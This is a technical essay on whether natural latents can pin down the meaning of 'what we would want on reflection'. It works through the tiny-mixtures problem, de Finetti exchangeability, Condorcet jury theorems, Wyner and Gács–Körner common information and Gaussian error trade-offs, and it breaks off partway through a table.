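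For Felix, the empty latent is almost perfectly natural. It is trivially redundant, and its mediation error is the information that he thinks the two lists share. There is a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that they share a million bits, so this error averages less than a billionth of a bit. For Nora, Ann's complete list is almost perfectly natural. It mediates exactly, and anyone can recover it exactly from Ann's outcome. Ben's outcome also gives the list, except in the 2⁻⁵⁰ case, so the redundancy error for his outcome is also below a billionth of a bit.

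Felix's V contains nothing, and Nora's contains a million bits. Both of them have followed the definition correctly.

The problem is worse in larger examples. If each outcome has n bits and each observer gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the errors are about n × 2⁻ᵐ bits and the divergence is about m bits, while the latents differ by n bits. If m is 100 and n is 2⁵⁰, for example, the errors are even smaller, but latents derived from distributions about 100 bits apart differ by more than a thousand trillion bits. No general bound based on the divergence alone can rule this out.

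Such cases are consistent with a related result by Wentworth and Lorell. They prove that if one distribution satisfies a condition such as mediation exactly, and another distribution diverges from it by at most ε bits, the second satisfies the condition with an error of at most ε. Nora's distribution falls short of exact redundancy by less than a billionth of a bit, so the result does not apply to it. Under Felix's distribution, the error for her latent is about a million bits.

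*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a later post, calls the tiny-mixtures problem the main remaining loophole in the argument for natural latents. It adds that the two agents could in principle resolve their difference by experiment, because they make different predictions. Nora and Felix would need to see Ann's and Ben's answers to only 100 of the million questions. If all 100 matched, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under independence, Felix would end up with odds of about 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favor of convergence. A single mismatch would force Nora to give up convergence altogether. But the experiment consists of running the deliberations, which never happens here, so Nora and Felix can disagree indefinitely.

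Some readers of the original post doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can overturn researchers' picture of the brain, even though it contains far fewer bits than the brain. On that view, we should expect Nora and Felix to use different concepts, because they believe very different things. This is a good defense of the mathematics, but it doesn't help anyone who wants V to fix the meaning of "what we would want on reflection". Nora would use the phrase to refer to a rich list of answers, Felix would use it to refer to nothing, and who is right would depend on evidence that neither can get.

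The same reader doubted that realistic agents, trained on somewhat different data, would differ in the way the two distributions do. The doubt has less force for deliberations, because moral philosophers do disagree about whether reflective people converge, though few would state their confidence as 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰. The dispute is a familiar one, and Michael Smith's theory depends on the answer.

### Building the latent by resampling

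One response is to blame the measure, since a small Kullback–Leibler divergence may not mean that two distributions are close in any useful sense. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for a related problem. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and can never exceed 1 bit. By that measure, Nora and Felix are almost as far apart as possible. But in the tiny-mixtures post, the researchers are reluctant to give up the Kullback–Leibler divergence because they hope to connect natural latents to thermodynamics and need a measure that fits.

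The post's own repair is to change the latent. Several variables can be approximately natural over the same distribution, and some stay closer to natural than others when the distribution changes. The resampling construction picks one in a standard way. For each observable, we draw a fresh value from its distribution given the other observables, and the latent is the collection of fresh values. With Ann and Ben, we would draw a new list for Ann using only Ben's list, and a new list for Ben using only Ann's. Information in both lists survives, but new random details replace the private ones. Because these details are random, the latent can meet only the stochastic form of redundancy.

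Resampling is also competitively optimal, meaning that if a good natural latent exists, the resampled one has errors that are larger by at most a bounded amount. Nobody therefore has to guess the latent in advance. The original proof requires at least three observables.

In Felix's model, the resampled latent is nearly always noise, with a tiny chance that it contains one of the real lists. In Nora's model, it nearly always contains the real list, with a tiny chance of noise. They still disagree by about a million bits over how much the latent reveals. But if they learned its value, their beliefs about Ann's and Ben's answers would differ by only about 100 bits on average, so they disagree mainly about which values to expect.

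The post proves a general version of this, with a bound it calls mediocre. The difference in what the latents imply about the outcomes is at most the original divergence multiplied by one plus the number of resampled variables. For Nora and Felix, the bound is 3 × 50 = 150 bits. For a separate deliberation by each of eight billion people, a 50-bit disagreement would give a bound of about 400 billion bits, which is useless if each person answers a few dozen questions. The post suggests using only a few observables at a time, and predicts that a better proof could improve the bound considerably.

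### Using one reference distribution

The tiny-mixtures post suggests instead assuming that the environment follows a single true distribution, and that both agents look for latents that are, as far as they can tell, natural over it.

Using the true distribution as the reference makes reasonable sense for a gas. For a fully specified deliberation, it amounts to taking the view of the all-knowing observer. If Christiano's modeled brain has a definite output, the true distribution gives that output a probability of 1, and the only latent is a constant. A specification with a lottery gives a true distribution with some entropy, but if Ann and Ben have separate lotteries, their outcomes are independent and share no information. The true distribution is the wrong reference here because it leaves out the ignorance that gave V its content.

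The reference could instead be a pooled opinion, meaning an average of several distributions with fixed weights. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that if everyone defines a latent by applying the same rule to the outcomes, its redundancy error under any one distribution is at most its error under the average, divided by that distribution's weight. If ten forecasters have equal weight and the error under the pool is 0.05 bits, the error for each forecaster is at most 0.5 bits. For a forecaster with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the bound is too large to be useful.

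This method can work well for Nora and Felix. They could pool their distributions equally and agree that V is the common list if Ann's and Ben's lists match, and blank if they don't. The posts do not discuss this rule. Under the pool, V contains about 500,000 bits. It mediates almost exactly, and one person's list leaves only 1 bit of uncertainty about V, since the other list may or may not match. By the theorem, Nora's and Felix's errors are each at most 2 bits, and the actual errors are almost zero. Although Felix expects V to be blank and Nora expects it to be full, they are now talking about the same variable.

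The rule works because the example has only two hypotheses, and a glance at the two lists would show which is true. Real disagreements about reflection include many intermediate cases, such as people who agree on most questions for different reasons, and it's much harder to find one rule that suits them all. Someone also has to choose the panel and its weights, and a panel of people like Nora would give a much richer V than a panel of people like Felix.

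### The Solomonoff version

The third repair, from *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, avoids probabilities over the observables. The paper describes a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those." The customer and the bartender need the same idea of which drinks count as "those." Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners who prefer the explanation that the shortest computer program can generate.

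The observables here are strings of data, and the information in a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string Λ mediates if the shortest description of all the data can consist of Λ plus a separate remainder for each data string. It is redundant if the shortest description of each data string alone can begin with Λ. The main theorem is analogous to the earlier one. If one string mediates and another is redundant, a short program can compute the second from the first. So if two strings each meet both conditions, a short program can compute either one from the other.

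Since there are no predictive distributions, Nora and Felix cannot disagree about them. But the theorem assumes that both parties use the same computer and have the same data. In the bar, both see every drink, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". For deliberations that are never run, the data would be the texts of Ann's and Ben's conclusions, which do not exist. A full specification may determine them, but two investigators can't look for the shortest description of texts that neither has.

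Even with the texts available, the method would need them to be long. The theorem holds only up to an error of roughly the logarithm of the data's length plus some constants, which is small compared with a long text but larger than a single yes or no. A reviewer also noted that the post gives no rigorous examples of such latents and no proof that they exist.

The assumption of a shared computer matters because the choice of machine affects which programs are short. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes this as a well-known problem for the whole approach. The usual reply is that inductors with different machines converge as they receive more data. That reply works for the drinks in a bar, but the inductors will receive no data from a deliberation that nobody runs.

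## Which deliberations should count as the separate variables?

Two investigators can agree on the probability of every outcome and still find different natural latents if they divide the outcomes into X1 and X2 differently. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as observables separated in space or time, but their theorems hold for any division that Alice and Bob share.

The separate variables could be Ann's and Ben's conclusions, the results of two runs of Ann's reflection, her views after a century and after a millennium, or what she thinks today and what she would think at the end. V would mean something different in each case.

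### Many runs of one person's reflection

In the specification above, a lottery sets the order in which Ann reads her library, so a second run with the same Ann and a fresh lottery may end differently. Yudkowsky expected this kind of variation. He imagined educating a hunter-gatherer named Fred until he could code an AI, and thought that different Everett branches of Fred (versions of him in the many-worlds picture of quantum mechanics) would probably write different AIs.

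Suppose we number the runs. Each has the same starting point and its own lottery, so the numbering is arbitrary, and the sequences yes-yes-no and no-yes-yes are equally probable. Variables like these, whose joint probabilities never change when they are reordered, are called exchangeable. They need not be independent, since the outcome of one run can be evidence about the next.

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless sequence of yes-or-no variables is exchangeable if and only if it behaves like repeated flips of one coin of unknown bias. There is then a single distribution μ over the bias p such that any particular sequence of n answers, k of them yes, has the probability

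∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

*Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) also gives Hewitt and Savage's more general version of de Finetti's theorem, for variables with many possible values. For Ann, p is the rate at which her reflection would end in yes. If her conclusion could take five values, p would be a list of five rates. Once we know p, the runs are independent, so p is always an exact mediator for repeated runs.

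As with the rolls of the die, one run reveals little about p, but a batch can reveal a lot. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that 90 percent or 30 percent of Ann's runs would end in yes. The observer's uncertainty about p falls on average from 1 bit to 0.70 bits after one run, and to less than 0.004 bits after 20. Two batches of 20 runs therefore have an almost perfect natural latent of 1 bit. If p could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each batch would reveal only a rounded value of p, and the rounding would leave some error however large the batches were.

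We assumed nothing about Ann's values to get this result. The same natural latent would exist if the question were which biscuit to eat, or if Ann settled every question with a loaded coin. It also exists when p is 0.6, when there is no definite answer to what she would conclude. A natural latent among repeated runs requires almost no assumptions, even if the runs all come from one simulator, and it shows only that the process has a stable distribution of outcomes.

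De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. Suppose Ann reads two books and always sides with the one she read last. We make two runs, one for each order, and toss a coin to decide which comes first. Her two answers are exchangeable, but they always differ, whereas two flips of one coin match at least half the time whatever its bias. Persi Diaconis gave an abstract version of this example. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, by Diaconis and David Freedman, shows that the error is small when the runs are a small part of a longer exchangeable sequence. If we take k runs from a sequence of n, and each run has c possible outcomes, treating them as independent draws from one unknown distribution changes the probability of any event by at most ck/n. For ten yes-or-no runs out of 10,000, this is 0.2 percentage points. Deliberations that are never run seldom need this correction,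 because a specification that gives every run a fresh random draw describes an unlimited number of runs.

A harder test is to vary the conditions between two batches of runs. Ann could deliberate with copies of herself in one batch and with her fiercest critics in the other. Runs from different batches would then not be exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem would not guarantee a latent common to both. If some feature of her conclusions could be recovered from either batch alone, we would have learned something about Ann that does not depend on her company.

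### Different people on the same question

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, if each voter is right more often than not and the votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes are usually not independent, even among people who never speak to one another, because the voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts, or sat in the same hot room.

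Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, distinguishes these common causes from private ones, such as one judge's bad night's sleep. He relies on Hans Reichenbach's principle that variables which do not influence each other are independent given their common causes. By this principle, the full set of common causes mediates between Ann's and Ben's conclusions. It would include human biology, any culture they share, and the information they both receive. If an observer doesn't know which way the library's arguments lead most readers, that unknown tendency is a common cause of everyone's conclusions, and V may describe the books.

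The content of a natural latent also depends on whose deliberations we compare. Suppose Ann and Ben come from the same town and Mei comes from a distant one. Each settles three yes-or-no questions, about cruelty, duties to parents, and art, and an outsider gives even odds on every answer. All three always agree about cruelty. Ann and Ben also always agree about parents, but Mei's answer is independent of theirs. Everyone's answer about art is independent of the others'. The natural latent over Ann and Ben contains 2 bits, and the one over Ann and Mei contains 1 bit. Over all three there is no exact natural latent. If the latent contains only the answer about cruelty, Ann and Ben still share 1 bit that it leaves out, their answer about parents. If we add that answer, Mei's answers leave 1 bit of the latent undetermined.

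A reader raised a similar problem under an early post by Wentworth and Lorell. In the reader's example, three boxes of donuts have the same proportion of big donuts, but only the first two have the same mix of vanilla and chocolate. Another reader proposed splitting each donut into its size and its flavor and looking for a natural latent over the sizes alone. Here we could likewise keep only the verdicts on cruelty. The second reader pointed out that some split will nearly always work, so it is worth measuring how much of the original information it keeps. Keeping only the verdict on cruelty preserves 1 bit out of 3.

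If researchers compare only people from one town, they may mistake local custom for human value. A better comparison uses people who share as little as possible apart from being human, though V could then contain very little.

### Individuals or groups

Under the same post, a reader asked about statistical generalizations, such as the claim that women are on average nicer than men. Nobody could learn this from one woman and one man. Wentworth answered that the average in a large sample hardly changes if we drop any one person, whereas recovering a latent from each individual requires something much closer to a universal generalization.

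Suppose 70 percent of humanity would conclude, on reflection, that future people matter as much as we do. A researcher could estimate that percentage closely from the answers of either of two random groups of a thousand people, but not from one person's answer. So the percentage is roughly a natural latent when each variable is a group's answers rather than an individual's.

With random groups, the result again follows almost automatically. If an observer knows nothing that distinguishes one person from another, their conclusions are exchangeable for her. Dietrich reports that Ladha made this assumption about voters in 1993. The latent is then the population's distribution of conclusions, which exists whether people agree or are evenly split. Groups from different societies provide a stronger test, because one group's percentages need not reveal the other's.

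Groups are also useful because people seldom reflect alone. Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating who you would become by making your decisions in a padded cell, and wanted the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another. But if all of humanity deliberated in one conversation, there would be only one outcome and nothing to compare it with. If only Ann and Ben talked, they might agree because Ben argues well, and their common causes would no longer fully mediate between their conclusions. We can let people talk within groups, keep the groups apart, and treat each group's conclusion as one observable.

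### Early and late stages of one deliberation

We could also use the states at two moments in a single run as the variables. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state. Over a suitable period, part of the state may be almost certain to stay the same while the rest loses nearly all trace of where it began. The conserved part is then an approximate natural latent over the states at the start and end of the period.

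Suppose Ann's state of mind has two parts. She is either impartial between people or partial to those close to her, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she switches. She also has a favorite author among four, and each year there is an even chance that she picks again at random. At the start, every combination is equally likely. We can take her initial impartiality or partiality as the latent:

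| Time between the two states | Information they still share, given the latent | Uncertainty about the latent, given the later state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.45 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 20 years | almost 0 | 0.02 bits |
| 20,000 years | 0 | almost 1 bit |

After one year, her favorite author still links the two states, so the latent does not mediate between them. After 20 years, the latent is very nearly natural. After 20,000 years, her initial attitude can no longer be recovered, and the two states share almost nothing.

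The conserved part is whatever reflection does not change over the chosen period, which could be Ann's deepest commitment or a prejudice she never notices. This division also gives an odd result in the case that defenders of reflection hope for, where Ann would reach the same wise conclusion from any starting point. Her starting point then gives no information about the conclusion, so the latent between them is empty. We could instead compare two late stages, such as years 900 and 1,000. That latent would contain the views she had settled into, including any she held because of the order in which she read things.

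### Present judgments and idealized ones

Comparing Ann's present judgment with her idealized one is practical because we can ask her for the first. But redundancy then requires that her present judgment alone reveal V, so V would contain only what we could learn without any deliberation, not what she would discover by reflecting. If today's judgments give no hint of the distant volitions that Yudkowsky allowed for, V can't include them.

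Present and idealized judgments can also share information without agreeing. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by the decision if his hatred faded. If reflection reversed every judgment of this kind, present judgments would predict idealized ones perfectly. Similarly, Dietrich notes that a voter who finds he is wrong more often than right can do better by reversing his judgments.

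The same is true of two people who always disagree. Each one's answer reveals the other's, so their answers share as much information as if they always agreed. The definition of a natural latent allows a different rule for reading V off each observable. Anyone who wants V to represent shared values should also require one rule, such as "yes means yes", to work for every observable.

### The population of questions

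The entropy of an outcome also depends on what varies. In Dietrich's analysis of voting, it is reasonable to treat votes as independent if the problem is fixed, together with all the common causes of the votes, but votes are correlated if the problem is drawn at random from a class such as all criminal trials. If 99 of the first 100 voters get a randomly drawn case wrong, the evidence is probably misleading, and the next voter will probably get it wrong too.

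Deliberations about value may have no independently correct answer, but the point about dependence still applies. Suppose 90 percent of people would answer yes to one question on reflection and 10 percent would answer yes to another, and an observer knows both figures. For either question alone, the answers of two randomly chosen people, Ann and Ben, share no information. Then someone picks one of the two questions at random and does not tell the observer which. If Ann answers yes, it is probably the first question, so Ben probably answers yes too. Their answers agree 82 percent of the time and share 0.32 bits of information.

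For one fixed question, a latent represents what the observer doesn't know about that question, such as which verdict people share. When the question is drawn from many, the latent varies with the question and represents the verdict that reflective people tend to reach on it. Such a latent need not vanish for someone who knows every outcome, because she still doesn't know which question was drawn. This removes the awkward result that V shrinks as people learn more, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Nora and Felix, who would still expect different rates of agreement.

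If we sample people as well as questions, the outcomes fill a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. The order of the rows and columns doesn't matter. Gavalakis and colleagues mention a version of de Finetti's theorem for such tables, the Aldous–Hoover theorem. For an endless table, we can write every outcome as

X(person, question) = f(a, b, c, d)

where a is common to the whole table, b belongs to the person, c belongs to the question, and d belongs to that one outcome, and all of these quantities are independent. Two people who answer the same question have only a and c in common, so a and c together mediate between their answers. By the central theorem, they also determine any V that each answer reveals, up to the redundancy errors.

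The amount of information in V depends heavily on the list of questions. Dietrich observes that we could make anyone look incompetent by choosing only problems that the person gets wrong, and the choice of questions can distort V in the same way. If Ann and Ben always agree on 80 percent of the questions and answer the rest as if by tossing separate coins, they agree 90 percent of the time and share 0.53 bits of information, provided yes and no are equally common. If we keep only the other 20 percent, they share no information. Adding many questions that nobody disputes would make V seem to contain a lot of information.

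Each observable below is the conclusion that one person, or one separate group, would reach on a question drawn at random from a list. X1 might be Ann's conclusion and X2 Ben's on the same question. The list is fixed in advance and includes only questions whose reflective answers we cannot already predict. Each question is phrased in both directions, so that a habit of saying yes is not mistaken for agreement, and the draw also picks the phrasing. Unless stated otherwise, entropies are averages over this draw and over any remaining uncertainty about how the deliberations would end.

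## How close to a natural latent can noisy conclusions come?

Long reflection is unlikely to remove every accident from people's conclusions. Even if V exists, Ann may misread an argument that Ben gets right, and then they will disagree. One disagreement in a thousand cases rules out an exact natural latent, so we need to know how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be at the same time. Information theorists have worked on closely related problems since the 1970s, though none of the work described here concerns deliberation.

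### What each person can extract, and what a full explanation takes

In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people can work out in common if each sees only their own data. Suppose Ann and Ben each know their own conclusion and must write down the same word, without conferring and without ever failing to match. The Gács–Körner common information, K, is the entropy of the most informative word they could write:

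K(X1; X2) = max H(W), where W = f(X1) = g(X2)

Here f and g are the rules that turn each person's conclusion into a word. The word is exactly redundant, so K is the largest content an exactly redundant latent can have.

Two years later Aaron Wyner asked how simple an explanation of the whole dependence could be. The Wyner common information, C, is the least information that an exact mediator can carry about the two conclusions:

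C(X1; X2) = min I(Λ; X1, X2), where I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates both K and C. For K, two traffic systems label the same passing objects, one with "car" and the other with the finer "sedan" or "SUV". Each system can work out on its own that an object is a light vehicle, and K measures common labels of this kind. For C, two microphones record one speaker, each with its own background noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, but the voice explains everything the recordings share, and C measures explanations of this kind.

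Now suppose that Ann and Ben each answer yes or no, that both answers are equally common, and that they disagree 10 percent of the time. All four combinations of answers can occur. When Ann answers yes, Ben may have answered yes or no, so he has to write the same word after either answer to match hers. The same is true when Ann answers no. The word can therefore never vary, and K is zero.

The mutual information is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For C, Wyner showed that the simplest full explanation is a hidden verdict that Ann and Ben each report with a small, independent chance of error. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so an error rate e has to satisfy 2e(1 − e) = 0.1, which gives about 5.3 percent. The formula for C is then

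C = 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(0.053) = 0.873 bits

The same calculation for other rates of disagreement gives:

| How often they disagree | K | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 18% | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

K falls from 1 bit to 0 as soon as any disagreement is possible, while I and C hardly change. This is because K depends only on which combinations are possible, however rare they are. A similar sensitivity to rare cases caused the gap between Nora's V and Felix's. In most realistic cases, then, there would be nothing that reflective people could all extract with certainty, even if they almost always agreed.

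C exceeds I because the full explanation contains information that the answers don't. When Ann and Ben both say yes, both are wrong about three times in a thousand, so someone who knew both answers still could not be certain of the hidden verdict.

Adding people can widen the gap between K and C. Karakasis and Saad report an example by Liu, Xu and Chen, restated here for Ann, Ben and Mei. Ann and Ben had the same teacher and always agree about duties to parents. Ben and Mei work in the same trade and always agree about property. Mei and Ann have the same religion and always agree about animals. An outsider gives even odds on each of these verdicts, and everything else about the three people is independent. Fully explaining what any two of them share takes 1 bit. Fully explaining the agreements among all three takes 3 bits, although K for all three is zero. In general, adding people never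 raises K or lowers C. A V that explained every agreement among eight billion people would have to include every local tradition.

### A sum rule for the errors

The gap between I and C determines exactly the minimum redundancy error of a full explanation. Let s1 be the information about Λ that Ben's conclusion adds for someone who already knows Ann's, I(Λ; X2 | X1), and let s2 be the reverse, I(Λ; X1 | X2). These are the redundancy errors in the stochastic form. They equal r1 and r2 if the latent is a function of the two conclusions, and are smaller if it also contains information that the conclusions don't determine.

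The chain rule for information lets us count what two variables reveal about a third by taking them one at a time, in either order. Counting what the two conclusions reveal about Λ, with Ben's first, gives

I(Λ; X1, X2) = I(Λ; X2) + s2

Next we count what Λ and Ann's conclusion together reveal about Ben's. If we take Ann's conclusion first, the total is I(X1; X2) + s1. If we take Λ first, it is I(Λ; X2) + m. The two totals must be equal:

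I(X1; X2) + s1 = I(Λ; X2) + m

Adding the two equations and cancelling I(Λ; X2) gives the sum rule:

s1 + s2 = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + m

For any latent and any distribution, the redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries beyond what the conclusions share, plus the shared information it fails to explain.

It follows that K ≤ I ≤ C. The common word W has no redundancy error, so its entropy is I − m, which can't exceed I. An exact mediator has m = 0, so it carries I + s1 + s2 bits about the conclusions, which can't be less than I. An exact natural latent has no mediation or redundancy error, so it exists only if K, I and C are equal. They are equal for Ann's and Ben's conclusions about cruelty and art if Ann and Ben never disagree about cruelty.

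For the pair who disagree 10 percent of the time, the redundancy errors of any exact mediator add up to at least C − I, which is 0.342 bits. Wyner's hidden verdict reaches this minimum, with a redundancy error of 0.171 bits on each side.

These 0.171 bits have a concrete meaning in a problem about sending messages. Robert Gray and Wyner considered a sender with two related lists, each meant for a different reader. One line goes to both readers, and each reader also has a private line. If the lists are Ann's and Ben's answers to many questions, the sender needs at least 1.469 bits per question in total. Wyner proved that at this minimum the common line must carry at least C, or 0.873 bits. Each private line then carries 0.298 bits, so each reader receives 1.171 bits to learn a one-bit answer. The surplus of 0.171 bits is information about the other person's answer, and it equals the redundancy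 error.

### The best latents for two yes-or-no answers

The deterministic form of redundancy also counts what neither answer reveals about the latent. In that form, the main options for the pair who disagree 10 percent of the time are:

| Latent | m | r1 | r2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Ann's answer | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Whether both answer yes | 0.007 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.476 |
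| Wyner's hidden verdict | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.596 |

A constant latent leaves all 0.531 bits of mutual information between the answers unexplained. Using Ann's answer as the latent explains all of it, but 0.469 bits of the latent remain unknown given Ben's answer. No function of the two answers has a lower total error than a copy of one person's answer. If Ann and Ben disagreed slightly more than 11 percent of the time, the constant would have the lower total error.

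The latent "both answer yes" is more interesting, because its total error is nearly as low and it treats Ann and Ben alike. Anyone who hears either of them say no knows its value for certain, and anyone who hears one of them say yes is 90 percent sure of it. Its largest single error is half that of copying Ann, so it is the better choice for an investigator who wants to keep that error as small as possible.

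Ben's answer is exactly as good a latent as Ann's, so two investigators could follow the definition equally well and still identify V differently, one with Ann's answers and the other with Ben's. Their versions of V would differ on one question in ten. Ann's answer mediates exactly and Ben's is redundant with a total error of 0.469 bits, so by the central theorem at most 0.469 bits of Ben's answer can remain unknown given Ann's. The amount that remains unknown is exactly 0.469 bits, so with errors this large V is only roughly one variable.

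### Conclusions on a scale

Many conclusions are matters of degree. Suppose that Ann and Ben each end with a number, such as the weight they give to people born a thousand years from now, and that the two numbers are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. K is zero for any correlation short of perfect. The other two quantities also have simple formulas:

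I = ½ log₂(1 / (1 − ρ²)) and C = ½ log₂((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

If ρ is 0.9, the numbers share 1.198 bits, and a full explanation carries 2.124.

An investigator might accept a small mediation error in return for a latent that is easier to recover. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, solved the corresponding version of Wyner's problem, in which the latent may leave up to m bits of shared information unexplained. They proved that no latent of any kind is simpler than the best Gaussian one and found its exact content. *Introduction*, the opening post of a forum series on Gaussian natural latents, connects the trade-off between the two errors to Wyner's question, and its author knew of nobody who had made the connection before. Putting Sula and Gastpar's formula into the sum rule gives the smallest possible redundancy error for each person, if the two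 errors are equal:

s1 = s2 = ½ log₂((1 + ρ) / (1 + α)), where α = √(1 − 2⁻²ᵐ)

α is the correlation that remains between the two numbers once someone knows the latent. For ρ = 0.9 the curve passes through these points:

| Mediation error m | Smallest redundancy error for each person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 |
| 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 |
| 1.198 | 0 |

The first increase in unexplained information reduces the redundancy error the most. Leaving 0.1 bits unexplained, about 8 percent of the information the numbers share, nearly halves the error. In the last row of the table, the latent is a constant and explains none of the shared information.

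At exact mediation the redundancy error is ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. The error therefore grows as Ann and Ben agree more closely, although we might expect closer agreement to make V easier to read off either of them. It grows because V also has to account for the tiny differences that remain between their conclusions, and the V that does so is about as close to Ben's number as to Ann's. Someone who knows Ann's number can locate V within a certain range, and learning Ben's number roughly halves the remaining variance. Halving the variance of a Gaussian quantity removes half a bit of uncertainty, however small the variance already was. If the two numbers were identical, either could serve as V and the error would be zero.

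The latent that makes all three errors equal leaves α = ρ/(1 + ρ). Each error is 0.183 bits when ρ is 0.9 and approaches 0.208 bits as ρ approaches 1. So when people agree closely but imperfectly on a scale, no latent can keep all three errors much below a fifth of a bit. At a correlation of 0.99, however, the numbers share 2.8 bits of information, so an error of a fifth of a bit is small by comparison.

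If Ann and Ben reach several numerical conclusions, the best latent may omit some of them. Sula and Gastpar show that any set of jointly Gaussian conclusions can be rearranged into separate pairs, each with its own correlation. The best way to divide a fixed allowance of mediation error is to give every strongly correlated pair the same amount and leave the weakly correlated pairs entirely unexplained. Suppose Ann and Ben's numbers have a correlation of 0.9 on future people and 0.3 on the value of art, and we allow 0.168 bits of mediation error. The best latent ignores art, which uses 0.068 bits of the allowance and leaves 0.1 for future people. Each person's redundancy error falls to 0.241 bits, from 0.652 with no mediation error. A V chosen this way would consist of the topics on which reflective people agree strongly, and topics with weaker agreement would drop out one at a time.

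Moral conclusions may not follow bell curves, and *Introduction* cautions that it's unclear how much the Gaussian results reveal about the general case. The half-bit floor depends on those results, but the sum rule doesn't. The yes-or-no pair has a different curve, and *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources* (2022) covers its trade-offs. The pair's exact mediators have redundancy errors of 0.171 bits a side when Ann and Ben disagree 10 percent of the time, and the errors shrink towards zero as disagreement becomes rarer.

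### Explanations that nobody can recover

A version of this problem arose in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated because one general factor influences all of them. In his model the scores are independent given the factor, so the factor mediates between them. In 1928 the statistician Edwin Wilson pointed out that the scores do not determine the factor, a problem called factor indeterminacy. The factor therefore satisfies mediation but not redundancy.

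This problem is worse than ordinary measurement error, because different hidden traits can fit the same people equally well. Suppose Ann's and Ben's numbers have a correlation of 0.5, and each is a hidden trait plus independent noise. The best estimate of the trait from both numbers captures two thirds of its variance. The other third is a remainder unrelated to either number. The trait is the estimate plus this remainder. The estimate minus the remainder is a different trait that has exactly the same relationship to both numbers and mediates just as well. The correlation between the two traits is only 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

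Two moral theorists could each describe a hidden variable that perfectly explains the agreement among reflective people, and the two variables could be mostly unrelated even though the theorists predict the same conclusions for everyone. No evidence about conclusions could then favor one variable over the other. The central theorem does not make the variables equivalent, because neither can be recovered from anyone's conclusions. So proving that some hidden variable explains people's reflective agreement would not be enough to give the phrase "what we would want on reflection" a definite meaning.

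More data shrinks the unrelated remainder. With ten people instead of two, and the same correlation of 0.5 between every pair, any two traits that fit have a correlation of at least 0.82, and with a hundred people, at least 0.98. But these figures are for the whole group's conclusions taken together. Redundancy requires each observable to reveal the latent on its own, so to reduce the error we have to put more data into each observable.

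### What repetition buys

Suppose V is a fair bit, such as whether promises to the dead should bind us, and that each run of a deliberation reports it correctly with probability 0.9, with independent errors. Like the disposition towards impartial concern in the earlier example, V then mediates exactly, but one run leaves 0.469 bits of it unknown. If the observable is a batch of runs, much less remains:

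| Runs in each batch | Bits of V that the batch leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.005 |

With nine runs, the majority is wrong about once in 1,100 cases. Two batches of nine therefore have an excellent natural latent, even though two single runs of the same process disagree 18 percent of the time.

The number of bits left over also limits how often we would misread V. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a forum post on the deterministic form, uses "approximately determined" to mean that very little uncertainty remains. It leaves open whether some function of the observable then equals the latent with high probability. For a variable with finitely many values, one does, because if we always guess the most probable value given the observable, our probability of error is at most half the number of remaining bits. With 0.005 bits remaining,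 we would misread V at most once in 400 times.

Nine never-run deliberations for Ann are as easy to specify as one, but a person can actually complete at most one run per question. Someone who has thought about promises for thirty years can't forget everything and start again with a different reading list. For this V, one run leaves almost half a bit unknown. Nine runs of Ann might also repeat a peculiarity of hers, such as a childhood grievance, and V would then be mixed up with her temperament.

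Nine different people could stand in for nine runs if their errors were independent, but members of one society probably share some errors. Suppose that in one society out of twenty, a shared influence reverses everyone's evidence about V, and nothing in their answers reveals this. Adding members reduces the uncertainty caused by independent errors, but however many we include, their conclusions leave at least h(0.05), or 0.286 bits, of V unknown.

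Repetition works differently if V is continuous. Let V be a person's ideal weight for future people, with a bell-curve distribution, and let each run report it with independent noise of the same variance as V itself. The average of a batch gets closer to V as the batch grows, but the redundancy error, s1 or s2, gets larger:

| Runs in each batch | Bits that the two batches share | Bits of V that one batch lacks and the other supplies |
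|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
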